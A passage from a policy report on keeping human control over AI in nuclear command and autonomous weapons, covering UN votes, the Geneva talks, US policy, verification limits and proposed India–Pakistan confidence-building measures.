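| India, October 2026 | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |

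A system like Perimeter could comply with the narrowest of these texts, because a leader's choice to switch it on in a crisis would be a human decision, even if machines did everything after that. None of the texts clearly rules out launch on warning or pre-delegation to a local commander, because a person still decides in both cases.

### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

The broadest text is *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution that Mexico proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

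The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution even though it cites their promise with approval.

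Most of these governments gave reasons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that the three Western powers objected because the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Pakistan said the text missed risks outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said that humans would make decisions on nuclear use. But the delegate also said that states did not share an understanding of the concepts involved and should not stigmatise a whole technology.

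Russia made the most probing objection, arguing in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that states have no agreed definition of AI or of human control, so any promise would be speculative and open to different readings. The differences between the existing promises support this. Russia concluded that a resolution was premature, but the lack of a definition is also a reason to start negotiating one. In its own report to the 2026 review conference, Russia says that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, which is vaguer than anything in the resolution.

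The votes suggest that nuclear-armed states will promise human control in their own words but do not want other countries to define it or ask for evidence. The votes do not show that these governments plan to automate a launch.

### The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons

Talks on conventional weapons have moved slowly for a different reason. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts them, has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty.

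The compromise, which delegates reached early on 21 November, gives a group of government experts two years to produce an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before to negotiate an instrument.

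Even a binding treaty might do little for crisis stability. The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons states could prohibit under humanitarian law and which they could only regulate. Such a treaty could still permit an autonomous strike on a radar used to detect nuclear missiles. To address nuclear risk, negotiators would need another rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems.

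### Why India and Pakistan disagree about binding rules

In 2013 Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted new international law. Pakistani diplomats argue that machines cannot apply the laws of war and that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and harder to contain. The second argument resembles the crisis stability argument. Pakistan has an interest in making it, since a ban would limit a technology in which India can afford to invest more. Pakistan's armed forces have meanwhile trained with loitering munitions and strike drones, so the country is also preparing for the possibility that no ban is adopted.

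India has called a binding treaty premature and preferred voluntary measures. Human Rights Watch said India, Russia, the United States and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations in 2021. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article by the retired Indian colonel DPK Pillay, explains India's position by arguing that treaties negotiated outside consensus bodies produce bans that the main military powers do not join. Pillay says India is open to robust legal rules within the convention, and wants India to help write them. After India's 1974 nuclear test, other countries set up export controls without it, and India spent decades negotiating exceptions.

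China's position gives India another reason for caution. Human Rights Watch recorded that China supported banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons. Under such a ban, China could still develop and stockpile them, and India would have to trust China not to use them in a Himalayan war.

The gap between India and Pakistan may be narrowing. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that encouraged completing the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Neither India nor Pakistan voted against it or abstained. But states are much more willing to discuss an instrument than to be bound by one.

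### American policy

American policy is strict about nuclear launch and permissive about conventional weapons. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Positive" implies that people must act for a launch to proceed, not merely fail to stop it. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. This wording is stronger than the 2022 paper's, which covered only critical actions.

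The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets a looser standard for conventional weapons, requiring only appropriate human judgement. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the directive bans none outright. In March 2026, the administration said American policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times.

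The United States has also become more hostile to international rules on military AI. It supported a general UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". A rival that believed every American promise could therefore expect a person to order any nuclear launch, but would have no assurance that a person would approve each drone attack on its missile launchers.

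### What an inspector could see

Under the expired New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors can't check human control with a similar count, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software and how its crew uses it, and it looks the same from outside either way.

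If a country has secretly put forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who examine 20 at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they examine 60, the chance is about 95%. But if the country keeps the software on a server and installs it during a crisis, the inspectors will find nothing even if they examine all 1,000.

Hardware is only weak evidence of whether a drone chooses its own targets. A drone that lacks the computing power to recognise a target cannot choose one by itself, but militaries have other reasons to install powerful processors, such as navigating when an enemy jams satellite signals.

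Records could help a rival check human control after an incident. A military could log each human approval and immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anybody alters the log. If a strike caused a crisis, the military could release the log, and its rival could compute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log after publishing the hash, but not that the log was accurate to begin with or that the officer who approved the strike had looked at the target. Releasing the log might also reveal how the weapon works.

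Klare and Liang of the Arms Control Association propose a rule that would be easier to check, under which any autonomous weapon would have to switch itself off if it lost contact with its operators. A rival could test compliance by jamming the link and watching what the weapon did. But the rule would also let an enemy with good jammers disable an entire fleet, so India would probably not accept it after its experience of jamming in May 2025.

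Nuclear command is even harder to inspect, because a government that showed a rival enough of its network to prove human control might also reveal how to attack it. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that the United States and China still disclose little about the role of AI in these systems. To compare how China, India and the United States use it, SIPRI (2026) had to supplement official documents with technical, media and industry reports. Klare and Liang recommend separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would make an accident less likely even if a rival could not confirm the separation.

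### Whether an unverifiable promise can still help

A promise that any government can easily make and nobody can check is weak evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival keeps people in control of its weapons. If every government would promise human control regardless of what it did, the promise should not change that estimate. If governments that keep people in control always make the promise and only 60% of the others do, the estimate rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. If fear of exposure cuts that 60% to 20%, the estimate rises to about 83%. A promise is therefore stronger evidence when defectors, journalists or captured weapons might expose a lie.

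Whether a promise is believable also depends on what a government could gain by secretly breaking it. A government with secure nuclear forces gains little by secretly automating its launch decision, and one that wanted an automated threat to frighten its enemies would announce it. So a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is fairly believable even without inspection. A promise to have people approve every drone attack is less believable, because a side that secretly broke it could gain seconds in a battle against an enemy that kept it.

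Promises also affect the government that makes them. Engineers who know that a person must approve an attack will design the controls for that step, and an officer who refuses to rely on a machine's warning can point to the policy. These effects can make a crisis safer even if the rival doubts the promise, but only if the government turns the promise into designs, orders and training.

A false promise of human control could be worse than no promise. In the earlier coastal radar example, a victim who wrongly believed that a person had approved the strike put the danger at 91% instead of 77%. A government that falsely claimed to approve every attack would therefore make its malfunctions look more like acts of war. If it then said a machine was responsible, it would be admitting that it had lied while asking its enemy to believe a convenient new explanation. It would do better to make a narrower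 promise that its forces could keep during a war.

### Proposals for the United States and China

American and Chinese experts put forward more detailed commitments in September 2026, after unofficial talks meant to inform both governments. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed the following:

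- AI must not independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems.
- Energy, finance, healthcare and other critical infrastructure should have special protection.
- The two militaries should have a hotline for incidents involving AI.
- Both governments should adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

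The ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would add most to existing promises, because it covers conventional and cyber weapons. It would be hard to apply where nuclear and conventional forces share communications relays, because a government may not want to reveal which relays carry its nuclear orders. The government could instead declare a large zone around several sites off limits to autonomous attack, which would protect a relay without revealing its exact location. But governments might also hide conventional forces in such zones, which would give a rival a reason to ignore the zones.

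Neither government has adopted the proposals. Donald Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and the Chinese government sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

Horowitz has suggested avoiding the software problem with an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules against dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks and agreed to meet regularly to discuss incidents. A similar agreement could specify how close uncrewed ships and aircraft may come to another country's forces, what signals they must give and whom each side should call after a collision. Each side could check compliance with ordinary radar and cameras, without inspecting any software, because the rules would cover only what a vehicle does. The agreement would be most useful before a war, when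 a collision or a mistaken shot could start the fighting, because neither side would keep its drones at the agreed distance once they were at war.

### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

India and Pakistan have more experience with this kind of agreement than their hostility suggests.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Record and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline, 1971 | Lets the two directors of military operations talk directly | India did not use it after the 2022 missile accident. It carried the ceasefire talks in 2025, after an unanswered call. |
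| Agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | Bans attacks on them and requires a yearly exchange of lists | The exchange has taken place every January since 1992. The text does not mention command centres or warning radars. |
| Airspace agreement, 1991 | Keeps combat aircraft 10 km from the other country's airspace | It dates from before armed drones and does not name them. |
| Missile-test agreement, 2005 | Requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | It leaves out cruise missiles. |
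| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Requires immediate notice of a nuclear-weapon accident that could cause fallout or nuclear war | It did not clearly apply to the unarmed BrahMos. |

The exchange of lists has the best record. In April 2025 Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, and the two countries fought the following month, yet they exchanged lists again in January 2026. The duty is simple and falls on a fixed date, and each side can immediately see whether the other has met it. The hotline has a worse record because it depends on one side choosing to call during an emergency and the other choosing to answer.

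### Four measures for India and Pakistan

A joint statement that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would be the easiest measure for India and Pakistan to agree on, since each has already said so separately. They could borrow the sentence that Biden and Xi used, which avoids the disputed word "meaningful". A bilateral statement would also not have to go through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country has joined. Pakistan told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that conclusions of the treaty's review conferences do not bind it. India has offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, but it should not make the joint statement conditional on such a commitment, because Pakistan's strategy relies on the threat of first use.

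The statement would change little by itself. Neither country is known to be planning an automated launch, and a lieutenant colonel using pre-delegated authority to fire a Nasr missile would still satisfy the requirement for a human decision. The two governments could make the statement more useful by also promising not to prepare nuclear weapons for use based on a warning from a single sensor or computer. Neither could verify that the other was keeping this promise, but both would have good reason to keep it.

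A drone-incident hotline would address a more likely problem. Given how the existing hotline has performed, another telephone would not help much by itself. The agreement would need to require a call within a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes, whenever a military lost control of an armed drone or missile near the border. The duty officer would need permission to call without waiting for ministers, and a prepared message giving the weapon's type, position, heading and warhead. A small drone flying at 100 km/h takes 30 minutes to cover 50 km, so the warning could arrive before the drone. A call about the BrahMos missile in 2022 might have come only after the crash, but it could still have helped Pakistani officers as they considered whether to retaliate.

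The hotline would not help if a government wanted to hide what it had done, as Pakistan apparently did when it denied sending drones in May 2025. A government could also falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident. To make that harder, the agreement could require the caller to help the other side destroy the weapon, for example by sharing its planned route. Militants and smugglers also fly drones across the border, so each side should be able to use the hotline to ask whether a drone belongs to the other's military.

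Without any agreement, each country could require a separate sensor and a second officer to confirm a target before its air defence crews fire at anything that might be a crewed aircraft. If this took 20 seconds, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h would move 5 km closer, and a battery with a range of more than 50 km would usually still have time to fire. A low-flying BrahMos missile would cover 19 km in the same time, over half the distance at which a ground radar might first detect it. The rule would therefore need an exception for fast missiles on course to hit the defended base, and crews would need to interpret the exception narrowly.

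A country can adopt this measure without trusting its rival, because it protects the country's own pilots and airline passengers even if the rival does nothing. A stricter version should apply to any weapon fired back across the border, since mistaken retaliation could start a war, a much greater harm than the loss of one aircraft that may follow a mistaken interception.

Extending missile-test notification to cruise missiles would close the most obvious gap in the existing agreements. A radar crew that knew about a scheduled test would be less likely to mistake it for an attack, but the notice would have to reach them, and Norway's apparently did not reach the radar crew in 1995. India and Pakistan would have to decide which launches to include, because ships and aircraft fire cruise missiles in routine training as well as in tests.

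A rule requiring three days' notice would not have prevented the alarm in 2022, because the launch was an accident. It might even have made the alarm worse, since an unannounced launch would have looked more like an attack if India had always announced its cruise missile launches. The two countries should therefore adopt the notification rule together with the duty to call about accidents, so that a country that launches a missile by accident calls the other before the other decides whether to retaliate.
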